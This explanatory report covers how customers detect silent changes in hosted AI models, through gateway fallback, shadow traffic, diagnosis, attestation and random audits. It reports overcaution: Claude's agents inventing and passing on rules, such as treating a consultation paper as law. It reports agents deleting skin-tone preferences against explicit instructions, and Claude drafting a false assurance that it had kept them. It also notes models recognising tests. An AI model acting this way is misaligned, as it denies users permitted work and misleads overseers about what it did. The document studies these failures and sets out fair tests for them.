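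*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Taking the majority result of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30 percent of that expected. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) likewise found that using two different models reduced shared failures, but that choosing them from different vendors made no further difference. A firm that monitors a vendor should still use another vendor's model for comparison, because the monitored vendor could change both of its own models at once.

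On some tasks, different models mostly make different errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations by four models from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error in only one of the translations judged. But fewer than half of the translations of those passages were judged, so some shared errors may have been missed. Models may also be becoming more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences models selected from texts. The agreement score was 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026.

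An alarm based on disagreement between two models can mislead when they make the same mistakes. Suppose the firm asks both models 100 yes-or-no questions about contracts. A gets eight wrong and B gets ten wrong, including one question that both get wrong, so they disagree on 16. Later A gets 15 wrong, and all seven of its new mistakes are on questions that B also gets wrong. The models now disagree on only nine questions, so A looks more reliable although it has become worse. The firm avoids this problem if its lawyers mark the answers.

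Overlap between the two models' failures becomes useful once the lawyers have marked the answers, because sending each contract to both vendors narrows the interval more when both models fail on the same contracts. In the example with 500 answers per group, the interval would narrow to about 1.9 to 10.1 points with a correlation of 0.43, or 1.1 to 10.9 with 0.21.

### What customer-side fallback misses

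With customer-side fallback, the firm's own software or gateway sends a request to vendor B when vendor A fails. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error can trigger the switch by default, including a rate limit, an outage, a moderation flag or a request too long for the model. *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the documentation for the widely used gateway LiteLLM, describes separate settings for content-policy errors, overlong requests and other failures. Cloudflare's *Fallbacks* describes switching after an error or a timeout.

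None of these triggers depends on the quality of the answer. A review that misses half the costly clauses still comes back with HTTP status code 200, which means success, so the gateway passes it on. Refusals from Anthropic's safety classifiers also come back with code 200, so a firm that monitors only error rates will miss those too.

The logs of switched requests don't allow a fair comparison, because the gateway didn't choose those requests at random. Suppose both models would pass 92 percent of short contracts and 70 percent of long ones. If the long ones exceed the gateway's time limit at A, they all go to B. A then has a 92 percent pass rate in the logs and B has 70 percent, even though the models are equally good. A's average could even rise after its service slowed down, because more of the hard requests would go to B. And if A silently weakened the firm's merger reviews, this would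 cause no errors, so the gateway wouldn't switch those requests to B.

Fallback can also hide a decline from the people best placed to notice it. Suppose A passes 92 percent of merger reviews, then starts to reject 10 percent of them with an error, at random. Without fallback, the firm's success rate would fall to 82.8 percent, and the lawyers would complain. If B handles the rejected requests and passes 89 percent of them, the overall rate is:

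0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 89 = 91.7 percent

The lawyers would hardly see a difference. To catch the change, the firm has to record the result of the first attempt as well as the final answer. LiteLLM's *reliable completions* describes a header that gives the number of fallbacks tried before a successful reply, and OpenRouter's replies include the name of the model that answered. The firm could set an alert for when the share of switched requests rises, even if every user gets an answer.

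OpenRouter moves requests between hosts of the same model by default, but switches to a different model only if the customer has listed one. A firm that monitors a model through OpenRouter should send all its requests to one host, or it may mistake a difference between two hosts for a change at one of them.

Fallback is still worth having for outages and withdrawals. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, GitHub's Copilot users were without it for 19 days, according to techtrenches.dev. The site recommends keeping a second model that already passes the customer's own tests. But a gateway adds a security risk. In October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM that stole credentials and could copy a gateway's stored keys for every provider. It was the second such attack on LiteLLM that year.

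### Randomised shadow traffic

Shadow traffic solves the selection problem by comparing a random sample of requests. The firm's software randomly selects, say, 10 percent of the contracts lawyers submit, before it has seen A's answers. Lawyers get A's answers as usual, but the software also sends a copy of each selected request to B and stores both answers. It keeps refusals, errors and timeouts in the sample, because dropping them would bring back the same bias.

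Someone then removes the vendors' names, shuffles the answers and gives them to lawyers to mark against fixed criteria. The lawyers shouldn't know the answers' dates either, or they might mark recent ones more harshly after hearing rumours of a decline. Mixing in some March answers would show whether the lawyers' standards had shifted by September. The blinding won't be perfect, since a lawyer may recognise a model's style.

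The big advantage of this design over canary prompts is that A receives only the firm's real requests, from its usual account, so there is no test to recognise. If a trigger rule covers some of the firm's work, the sample will contain affected answers in about the same proportion as all the firm's requests. As with canaries, a random sample may contain few merger agreements, so the firm could copy a larger share of them and adjust the overall average to compensate.

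Using other models to mark the answers would save time, but they make related mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Adding more judges helps less than it seems. If every pair of *n* judges has a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 provide about as much information as 2.1 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a similar figure, 2.0 to 2.5, for nine models from seven families. The firm's lawyers should therefore mark at least a random part of the sample themselves.

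Their time is likely to be the main cost. In the harder version of Sánchez's test, where models had to find evidence among irrelevant documents, answers cost about $0.29 to $0.81 each, depending on the model. At those prices, 1,000 shadow answers from B would cost $290 to $810. Marking 2,000 answers from both vendors at five minutes each would take about 167 hours. The firm also has to adapt its prompts to B and maintain a second contract.

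Copying requests to B needn't delay users, because the software can send the copy after returning A's answer. But detection is slow, since a firm that samples 10 percent of its 5,000 monthly requests needs a month to collect 500 pairs of answers, plus time to mark them. If the model can send emails or edit files, the firm has to block those actions for the shadow copy, or B might repeat a task that A has already done.

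Confidentiality may be the hardest obstacle, because the firm would be sending real client contracts to another company. The firm could replace the names in B's copy and send A the original, so a rule triggered by a client's name would still apply at A. B's task would then differ slightly from A's, but the difference would largely cancel out of the before-and-after comparison if the firm always made the same replacements. The firm could also avoid using a second vendor by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

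The post on techtrenches.dev reports finding no published case of a company using disagreement between models as a live alarm and giving its false-alarm rate. Until someone publishes such a rate, a firm should estimate it from its own data, ideally from several months when it has no reason to suspect that the model changed.

### What a provider's fallback notice means

With provider-side fallback, the provider answers with a different model from the one the customer requested. Anthropic can now do this when its safety classifiers decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who turn on fallback can use the model Anthropic recommends or name up to three alternatives from a permitted list. The reply then includes several fields that the customer can log.

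| Field | What the customer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "stop_reason" | Whether the request ended in a refusal |
| "stop_details" | The category of a final refusal, such as cybersecurity or frontier AI development, if there is one |
| "model" | Which model produced the returned answer |
| "fallback" block | Which model declined, which took over and the category that triggered the switch |
| "usage.iterations" | Every attempt, with its model and token counts |

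The firm can use these fields to calculate how often each kind of contract triggers a switch, and to mark the fallback model's answers separately. If 3 percent of its merger reviews went to an older model in March and 12 percent did in September, it has a documented explanation for at least part of a fall in quality. Only a classifier's decision triggers this fallback, so the notices don't cover rate limits, overloads or server errors, which the customer receives as errors.

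Counting only the "fallback" blocks would miss some switches. After a conversation has fallen back once, Anthropic can send later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies have no "fallback" block because no model declined that turn, but the "model" field and the list of attempts still identify the model that answered. If a reply is streamed, meaning its text arrives as the model writes it, and the switch comes partway through, the opening message has already named the original model, so the firm also has to read the later records.

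The same setting can work differently through a gateway. OpenRouter accepts a "fallbacks" list in Anthropic's format but applies its own routing, which by default can switch models after any error. A firm that moved from Anthropic's service to OpenRouter could therefore see more switches even if Anthropic's classifiers had not changed.

A missing notice means only that the provider reported no switch of this kind. If the provider added a hidden instruction, lowered the model's effort or altered its activations, the requested model would still produce the answer, and the "model" field would be correct. Neither Fable 5's original safeguard nor Anthropic's 2025 routing error involved a fallback. Even a year of replies without a notice would therefore be no evidence against a change made without a fallback.

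## Finding the cause of a discrepancy

Suppose the law firm's merger canaries used to pass 90 percent of the time and now pass only 80 percent. A rule aimed at the firm could have caused the drop, but so could many ordinary things, most of which are easier to test. The firm should test those before it accuses anyone.

### From an alarm to a cause

The firm should save the evidence right away, because logs expire and programs update themselves. For each affected request, it should keep the exact text, the settings, the account, the time, the model label, the request's identifier, the stop reason and any record of a fallback. It should also note the versions of its own software and of any gateway. If the model works as an agent, which carries out long tasks by running programs and editing files, the firm should also keep the record of every action, the messages between agents and the file history.

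Customers who save their logs can measure problems that they would otherwise only suspect. Rentier Digital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* describes how an AI director at the chip maker AMD audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions and filed the results on 2 April 2026. Anthropic confirmed the faults 21 days later. One symptom was the model editing files it hadn't read, which anyone with the logs can count week by week. The audit came before the length limit of 16 April, so it could have detected only the two earlier changes.

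Next, the firm repeats the test on canaries it hasn't used. If the first alarm was due to chance and the test has a 4 percent false-alarm rate, the repeat has a 4 percent chance of raising another. If the repeat raises no alarm, the first may have been due to chance, or a real fault may have ended overnight, so the firm should keep testing for several days, including at the hour when the trouble began.

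To check whether its own changes caused the drop, the firm can resend a request saved beforehand, word for word, straight to the provider. If the answers are still good but the same contract gets worse ones through the firm's current software, the cause is probably on the firm's side, perhaps a new prompt template or different retrieved passages. Moving to a new model version is also a change on the firm's side. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, so upgrading also changes how often an older model answers.

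If the drop remains, the firm starts with a request that scores poorly and changes one thing at a time: the subject, the account, the host or the hour. If it changed the account and the host together and the score recovered, it wouldn't know which one had mattered. Changing one thing at a time also works for a rule that requires two conditions, such as this firm's account and a merger agreement, because removing either condition restores the score. But if the provider weakened all of the firm's requests and also everyone's merger reviews, the score would recover only when the firm changed both the account and the subject. The two-by-two design described earlier covers that combination.

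Lawyers should mark all these answers blind, as in the earlier comparisons. The firm can then send the provider the request identifiers and the measured pass rates, and ask whether a filter, fallback, added instruction or experiment affected those requests. The provider can check a question that specific against its own records, but it will probably just deny a general accusation. If the provider reports a fix, the firm can rerun the canaries to see whether the score recovers.

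| Possible cause | Result that would favour it | What else could produce that result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | The drop disappears in a larger repeat test | A brief fault that has ended |
| Changed software around the model | Saved requests sent straight to the API do as well as before, but the same task does worse through the product | A rule that the provider applies only to that product |
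| Routing bug | The same request sometimes fails, often in clusters by hour or session, and other clouds do better | A provider that deliberately sends some requests to a cheaper model |
| General update | Unconnected accounts see a change at the same time, on many subjects | A fault in servers that all customers share |
| Limit set in training | Every account and cloud gets worse answers on one subject from the new version, but not from the old one | A content rule that the developer applies everywhere, or an accidental weakness in the new version |
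| The model's own mistaken caution | The logs show the model inventing a rule and following it later, and work improves when the user removes the rule | A hidden instruction or training that encourages caution |
| Targeted rule | The same request repeatedly does worse from the firm's account than from comparable ones | A routing bug that keeps sending one account to the same faulty server, or a lower service tier |

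Timing can help distinguish a training limit from a content rule. A training limit arrives with a new version of the model, while a provider can switch on a content rule at any time.

### The accusations against Claude

In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work, particularly on machine learning. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes the evidence they published. Several of them had used Neon, a new model in Google's Gemini 4 family, to look for signs of sabotage or redo the work.

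Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote that when Claude models are used for research, they "try to sabotage the work at every stage". According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, he also has a contract with Anthropic. He said that when he challenged Claude, it called the problem a mistake without explaining further. He built a tool called DoNotSabotage, which sends research work to OpenAI's Astra or to Neon instead. Neither account mentions any logs or measurements from him, so outsiders can't check the claim.

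The pixel artist Astropulse, who makes the Retro Diffusion image models, published pictures comparing two models. The one Claude had helped to build still produced broken sprites (small game images) after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Neon produced clean sprites after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution examples, even though the code passed its tests. He had not seen these problems on an earlier, smaller model.

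Edwin Arbus, who handles communication with users at Anthropic, replied that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If so, Neon could build on Claude's code and failures, which would give almost any second attempt an advantage. Arbus asked for the session identifiers, and Astropulse said he was "collecting a packet".

The comparison also had only one run on each side, so Neon would have come out ahead half the time even if the two models were equally good. A fair rerun would give both models the same starting files, instructions, data and computing time. With five runs each, if the models were equally good, all five Neon runs would beat all five Claude runs only once in 252 times. Astropulse could also have a new Claude session continue from the old one's work. If that session fixed the sprites too, the second attempt probably mattered more than the choice of vendor.

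Jake Kozloski, the chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, published the most detailed evidence. He had asked Neon to check Keeper's code for sabotage by Claude. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimates IQ. Kozloski then posted four redacted exhibits and a timeline. An engineer had drawn them from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and code history, and Neon had summarised them.

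According to the timeline, an engineer told Claude on 15 October to test every preference about looks, including skin tone. On 20 October, Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about an hour and a half, two of Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity, as a "protected trait", and then skin tone.

On 22 October, Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, its review agent recommended leaving the decision to a human, but another agent deleted the preferences. Claude then reported fixing "two real problems". On 19 November, Claude drafted a message assuring the lead that it had kept all the preferences. Eleven minutes later, it recorded that a seventh of the members it had sampled were left without usable preferences about looks. The next day, an agent on a different task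 repeated the rule that skin tone was protected.

Keeper says about 6.5 percent of members with preferences about looks lost all of those preferences. The code dropped a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too. It also dropped preferences about features that Keeper's model doesn't track, such as freckles, so not every loss came from a judgment about protected traits.

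A commentator known as Crémieux, whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, objected to the word "silently". Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that "the fix drops those preferences", and the summary sent with the code for review included a line about it. Kozloski replied that the company ships about a million lines of code a week, that only an automated reviewer had read every line of this code, and that nobody had requested the rule.

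Keeper's records are much stronger evidence than a user's impression, because the agents wrote the logs before anyone accused Claude. The records support Kozloski's claims that Claude's agents contradicted their instructions and that Claude drafted a false report about the result. They don't show why the agents did it, or that Anthropic was involved. Kozloski was still collecting logs about the IQ model, so the accusation about that model was based on Neon's finding.

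### Anthropic's reply and Fable 5.2's training limits

Arbus wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" and that other agents sometimes identify its ordinary mistakes. According to Soha, Arbus told Schirano that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research while the model is running, though it did so for two days in June under Fable 5's hidden safeguard. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* reports that Arbus acknowledged a limit on Fable 5.2's AI research abilities, which he said makes the model less capable but doesn't make it silently sabotage work.

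In the notation used earlier, the June safeguard sent some requests to *M*′, while the limit in Fable 5.2 is part of *M*. Every customer gets the same weights, so comparing accounts or clouds wouldn't reveal the limit. Comparing Fable with Mythos wouldn't either, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). To detect it, a customer would have to compare Fable 5.2 with an earlier version or with another vendor's model.

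METR, which tests AI models, had a closer reference. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. thezvi thinks Anthropic may have weakened the release on purpose, to keep its estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research below a twofold threshold in its safety policy. This motive is a guess, and the two versions may differ for other reasons.

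Arbus's distinction helps with diagnosis, but either kind of limit could give an engineer working on a training pipeline a worse answer without notice. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that, according to Fable 5.2's documentation, the training limits don't affect ordinary programming. A customer could test this by giving Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same AI research tasks and the same ordinary programming tasks. If only the research scores were lower for Fable 5.2, that would fit Anthropic's description. If both were lower, the limits might affect more tasks than Anthropic intended, or the new version might just be worse at programming.

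Fable also has a visible restriction on AI research, which developers should check for first. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's documentation lists "frontier_llm" as a refusal category and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. If a refusal of this type was recorded, it explains the missing answer, and developers don't need to assume a hidden rule.

Arbus attributed much of the reported behaviour to "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". He said Anthropic sees this in its own work and in Opus 5.5, which doesn't have Fable 5.2's training limits. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that his temporary remedy is to ask Claude to review the rules it has made during the task and drop those it no longer needs. Anthropic is working on a fix for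 later versions but has given no date.

Asking Claude to drop its rules can remedy overcaution and also test whether overcaution caused the problem. If the work improves, overcaution becomes a more likely cause. But any second look might fix ordinary mistakes, so the customer should also ask some sessions to check their work without mentioning rules. Overcaution explains the problem only if the request about rules helps clearly more than the general one.

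Other complaints also describe what looks like overcaution. Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio, said Claude had treated a four-day-old, non-binding consultation paper as law and broken advertising tracking for 60 percent of the players testing his game. In his own audit, he found 58 such policies in the game but attributed only about 40 to AI agents. He attributed the rest to teammates or to default settings that nobody had built yet.

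Keeper could test the explanation by restoring its files and instructions from October and running the task again, asking Claude to keep skin-tone preferences in some runs and eye-colour preferences in others. If Claude dropped skin tone in 6 of 20 runs and eye colour in none of 20, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 2 percent of the time. Running the same tasks from an account unconnected to Keeper would help to test for a rule about Keeper, and running them on other vendors' models would show whether only Claude behaves this way.

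### Why a model's confession is poor evidence

Some users treated Claude's admissions as evidence. When one pressed it about the Keeper story, Claude answered, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", but added that it could not "confirm or rule out a motive". Claude presumably had no access to Keeper's code or logs in that conversation, so it could judge only the story it had been given.

Asking the model in the session that did the work isn't much better. It can reread the conversation and write a plausible explanation, but that explanation may not match what caused the original choice. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, argued in a blog post that asking a model about its own behaviour proves nothing. El Observador and Soha report his point that a chatbot confronted after a frustrating session will usually apologise, even if its original decision was right.

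A confession is useful only if guilty models confess much more often than innocent ones. In symbols:

odds after confession = odds before × P(confession | sabotage)/P(confession | no sabotage)

Suppose the chance of sabotage is 1 percent before the confession, and a guilty model would confess 99 percent of the time. The confession raises the chance of sabotage to only 1.1 percent if an innocent model would confess 90 percent of the time, but to 50 percent if an innocent model would confess 1 percent of the time. A user can estimate how often innocent models confess by accusing Claude in sessions where experts have found nothing wrong with the work. None of the accusers appears to have tried this.

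Logs written during the work don't have this problem, because nobody had yet asked for an apology. They can still contain mistakes and false statements, as Keeper's do, but an engineer can check them against the code.

### Asking a rival's model to find sabotage

A reviewing model can also give users the answer their question suggests. Kozloski said he simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. He therefore told Neon whom to suspect and of what, and gave it no innocent code for comparison. Even a low error rate can also produce many false reports when there is a lot of code. At a million lines a week, Keeper would have produced about six million lines between 15 October and 27 November. If a reviewer wrongly flagged one passage in every 100,000 lines, it would report about 60 cases of sabotage even if all the code were innocent.

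A developer known as Wappy, who is building software for running models locally, used an even more leading prompt. He asked Neon to find where Opus had "put up unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classified 142 of 413 Opus code changes, or 34 percent, as "security theater". Wappy also found that his processors sat idle 74 to 84 percent of the time while Claude's agents kept checking for messages. Others can verify the idle time from usage records without accepting Neon's opinion of the code.

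The 34 percent is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often Neon flags good code. If *F* is the share of changes that the reviewer flags, *a* its false-alarm rate and *d* the share of real faults that it catches, the estimated share of faulty changes is:

(*F* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*)

If Neon flags 30 percent of good changes and 80 percent of faulty ones, Wappy's result implies that about 9 percent of the changes were faulty. If it flags 5 percent of good changes and still flags 80 percent of faulty ones, the estimate rises to 39 percent. AgentProv, the test described earlier that compares models' tool choices, was similarly prone to false positives when someone added rules for calling tools.

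A biased reviewer can still find a real fault. Keeper's exhibits include code that lists skin tone as a protected field, and an engineer can confirm what that code does. But the code doesn't show whether Claude's agents meant to do harm, and Neon's use of "intentionally" doesn't help settle that.

### A fair version of the test

A fair test would use code whose faults the organisers already know. They could collect 200 small programs, 50 each from Claude, Gemini, an OpenAI model and human programmers, all written to similar specifications. Experts would check that every program was correct, then plant one fault in each of 25 programs from each source. They could base the faults on the accusations, for example by dropping a user's preference, withholding high-resolution training images or capping the length of an answer.

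The organisers would then remove names, comments and commit messages, apply the same formatting to every program and shuffle them. This would make it harder for the reviewer to recognise a model's style, though it might still do so. The organisers should ask the reviewer to report any departure from the specification, with the line number and the effect, and shouldn't mention sabotage or a vendor. They should use several reviewers, including Claude and human programmers, because a model may be lenient towards its own company's models.

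If a reviewer flags 10 of the 100 clean programs, its false-alarm rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. The organisers can use this range in the formula above. They should also calculate the rate separately for each source, since a reviewer that finds more faults in clean Claude programs than in clean Gemini ones is biased.

The organisers could test the method used in November by making two additions. First, they could measure the effect of naming a suspect by giving some reviewers the same programs with the label "written by Claude" attached at random and an instruction to look for sabotage. Second, they could replace some of the planted faults with accidental bugs from real projects. If the reviewer attributed accidental and planted faults to sabotage equally often, its opinions about intent would be no use as evidence.

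Test tasks should also be realistic, because models may recognise a test. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A test of whether Claude itself damages projects should therefore use whole projects and long tasks, with faults that matter to the project's owner.

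### What the public evidence supports

The dates rule out both Fable 5.2's training limits and Fable 5's hidden safeguard as explanations for Keeper's skin-tone rule. Claude's agents introduced the rule in October, and the code record lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and Anthropic had announced the end of the safeguard in June. The safeguard also targeted the development of frontier AI models, which has little to do with matchmaking preferences.

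Some critics nevertheless shared the original Fable 5 card as proof of current sabotage. Freedom Bunker reports that this version is still on Anthropic's site and lacks the revised card's changelog, so a reader could easily mistake it for the current one.

Overcaution best fits Keeper's logs, because they show agents inventing a rule and later agents copying it. No outsider appears to have measured how often Claude does this, or whether other vendors' models do it less. The published evidence gives no reason to think Anthropic targeted Keeper, but it can't exclude a hidden rule because it doesn't include a matched comparison between accounts.

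The Retro Diffusion case and Schirano's broader claim remain unresolved. Either could involve ordinary mistakes, overcaution or, if the work used Fable 5.2, the limits set in training. Breunig rejected the confessions as evidence but still thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, citing its admission about Fable 5.2. Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur known online as Beff Jezos, asked Anthropic for third-party benchmarks or audits showing that Claude doesn't sabotage machine-learning research.

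## Proof and disclosure from the provider

An outside audit of the kind Verdon asked for could use evidence that customers can't collect. The provider knows which weights it loaded, what instructions it added to a contract review and why the request went to a particular server. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that hosted services give no cryptographic evidence for their model names. A provider could supply that evidence, or it could open its records to inspection and accept a duty to report changes.

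### Attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the machine's owner. The hardware encrypts the memory, so even the provider's administrators can't read or alter what runs there. Cai and colleagues describe running a language model this way, with a sealed virtual machine on the main processor and a sealed Nvidia chip for the model.

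As the machine starts, it computes a hash of the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. The start-up software then checks the disk that holds the serving program, and the serving program checks the hash of the model's weights. The provider can't change any of these without failing a check or changing a hash.

The serving program also creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one inside the sealed area. The processor signs the attestation, a report of the measurement, with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

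Before sending a contract, the law firm checks the report's signature and compares the measurement in the report with the one it expects. It also checks that the encrypted connection uses the sealed program's public key. Without this last check, the provider could show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another.

The firm needs the source code to know what measurement to expect. Cai and colleagues' design therefore requires the provider to publish the serving program, though the weights can stay private. If they do, the firm can still check that the same model name always has the same hash, but it can't tell from the hash whether the model is any good. Two customers can also compare hashes to confirm that they're getting the same weights.

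Sealing the connection also makes some kinds of targeting harder. Routing software outside the sealed area can't read the contract, so it can't pick out merger agreements by their text. It can still see a request's size, timing and network address, and could use those to send the firm's longest documents to another machine. The firm would catch this if it checked the attestation for every connection and the other machine couldn't produce the expected report.

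### The cost of trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without trusted hardware | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
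| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

The 3 percent loss probably matters most to providers, because they charge by the token and serve many customers at once. But Guo and colleagues cite a different study in which the overhead on the same type of chip was about 20 percent. A test of one small model on one chip also doesn't show how large the overhead would be for a model spread over many chips.

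Trust and hardware support may be bigger obstacles to attestation than speed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that attestation only moves the customer's trust to the chip's manufacturer. The customer has to rely on the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing. Attestation also requires particular chips, and the paper notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A provider that serves one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic did in 2025, might be able to attest only part of its service.

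### Random audits

With verifiable computation, the provider proves that it calculated an answer correctly, and the customer can check the proof with much less work than repeating the calculation. Proving every answer would take far too much computation, so in IMMACULATE, a system by Guo and colleagues, the provider has to prove only a small random sample.

The provider first publishes a hash of the model it claims to run, which commits it to that model without revealing the weights. With each reply, it also sends a hash of the token scores from which it chose the words. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then identifies itself after receiving an answer and demands a proof. By then the provider can't change the scores it committed to.

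The proof reruns the promised model on the same answer at full precision, keeping the original run's tokens so that the two answers can't diverge. At each token, it compares the two runs' probabilities. The auditor receives the distribution of the differences and learns nothing else about the model.

In tests with Llama 3 70B, honest 16-bit service produced a total variation distance above 0.1 at 0.017 percent of tokens. The figure was 1.7 percent when the provider quantized the model to 8 bits and 11 percent when it substituted the 8B version. An auditor can flag an answer in which too many tokens differ this much. Across four models and three sets of questions, the test flagged between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of answers from 8-bit models. For the two models that the team replaced with smaller ones, it flagged between 42 and 99 percent. The team estimates that the test would flag fewer than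 one honest answer in 100,000, but it extrapolated this rate because it tested too few requests to observe one that low.

Recording the scores reduced throughput by 1 percent or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, so proving a half-minute contract review would take between three and eight hours. The prototype ran the proofs inside a trusted execution environment on the main processor, which avoids the need for special graphics chips but still requires the auditor to trust a hardware manufacturer.

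Guo and colleagues suggest running about 3,000 audits a day and raising an alarm if four answers are flagged. An honest provider would almost never trigger it. If a provider cheated on 10 percent of requests and the test flagged only one in 100 of the affected answers, the alarm would go off on about 35 percent of days. The provider would have about a two-in-a-million chance of going a month without an alarm.

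The 10 percent figure rests on an assumption about the provider's motive. Guo and colleagues consider a provider that cheats to save money, and cheating on a handful of requests saves almost nothing. But a provider may have other reasons for targeted drift. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 covered an estimated 0.03 percent of traffic, so 3,000 random audits a day would have included about one affected request. Even if the test had flagged every affected request, the alarm would have gone off on only about 1 percent of days. An outside auditor's requests would never trigger a rule that applies only to the law firm's account.

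The firm could get around this by demanding proofs for its own requests, since every reply already comes with a commitment. Suppose the provider uses a smaller model for 30 percent of the firm's requests, and the test flags 42 percent of those answers. If the firm asks for proof of 23 randomly chosen answers, it has a 95 percent chance of at least one flag. The test should also detect an added instruction or a steering vector that changes the token probabilities enough, because the proof starts from the firm's own request and the committed model. But the provider would have to agree to produce proofs for any customer who asked, and they are slow to produce.

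### Replaying an answer

If the firm has the weights, it can check answers without a cryptographic proof. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that sampling is only random until someone knows the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise *g* to each token's score *ℓ*, scaled by the temperature *T*, and taking the highest total:

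*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

With the same weights, request and seed, the firm can recalculate these totals and see which token the server should have chosen. Suppose the temperature is 1, "four" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, and "nine" has a score of 1.5 and noise of 1.1. The totals are 2.3 for "four" and 2.6 for "nine", so the server should choose "nine". If the provider's answer has "four" instead, the discrepancy is 0.3. Rounding might explain that, but a discrepancy of 3 would be much harder to explain. The firm averages the discrepancies over many tokens and compares the result with the usual level for honest servers.

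The statistical tests described earlier check whether an endpoint's answers come from the right distribution, and many different answers could pass. A replay with a known seed leaves the provider almost no choice of output. In the team's experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The method distinguished 4-bit models from honestly served ones almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

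Hardware differences weaken the test. When the team pooled results from different chips and server setups, it could not reliably detect the smallest changes to one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, including a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. It could detect them when the verifier used the same setup as the provider.

This method suits the law firm unusually well if the provider serves a model with published weights. The firm can replay its real merger reviews afterwards, so it doesn't need to send probes that the provider could recognise as tests. At temperature zero the noise disappears, so the firm doesn't need the provider to share a seed. If the provider had added an instruction to keep merger reviews brief, the answers would probably differ from the replay at many tokens.

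Karvonen and colleagues also have a version that compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But the activations show only that the genuine model processed the text. A provider could write a poor review with another model, run the genuine model over it and send the matching activations. This costs at least as much as honest service, so it wouldn't help a provider trying to save money, but one that wanted to weaken certain answers for another reason might accept the expense.

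### Proofs for closed models

Customers of closed models can't replay anything. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted models, compares three other ways for a provider to prove what it ran, all of which require the provider's cooperation. One of them, zkLLM, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to the survey, each proof takes up to 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and that time may cover only one pass through the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer token by token would take about 18 days.

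Song tries to make such proofs practical for ordinary commercial servers. The provider publishes a single code that commits it to the weights, the number format, the hidden prompts and the rule for sampling tokens. After each answer, a separate program proves that randomly selected calculations match that commitment. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and the prompts stay secret.

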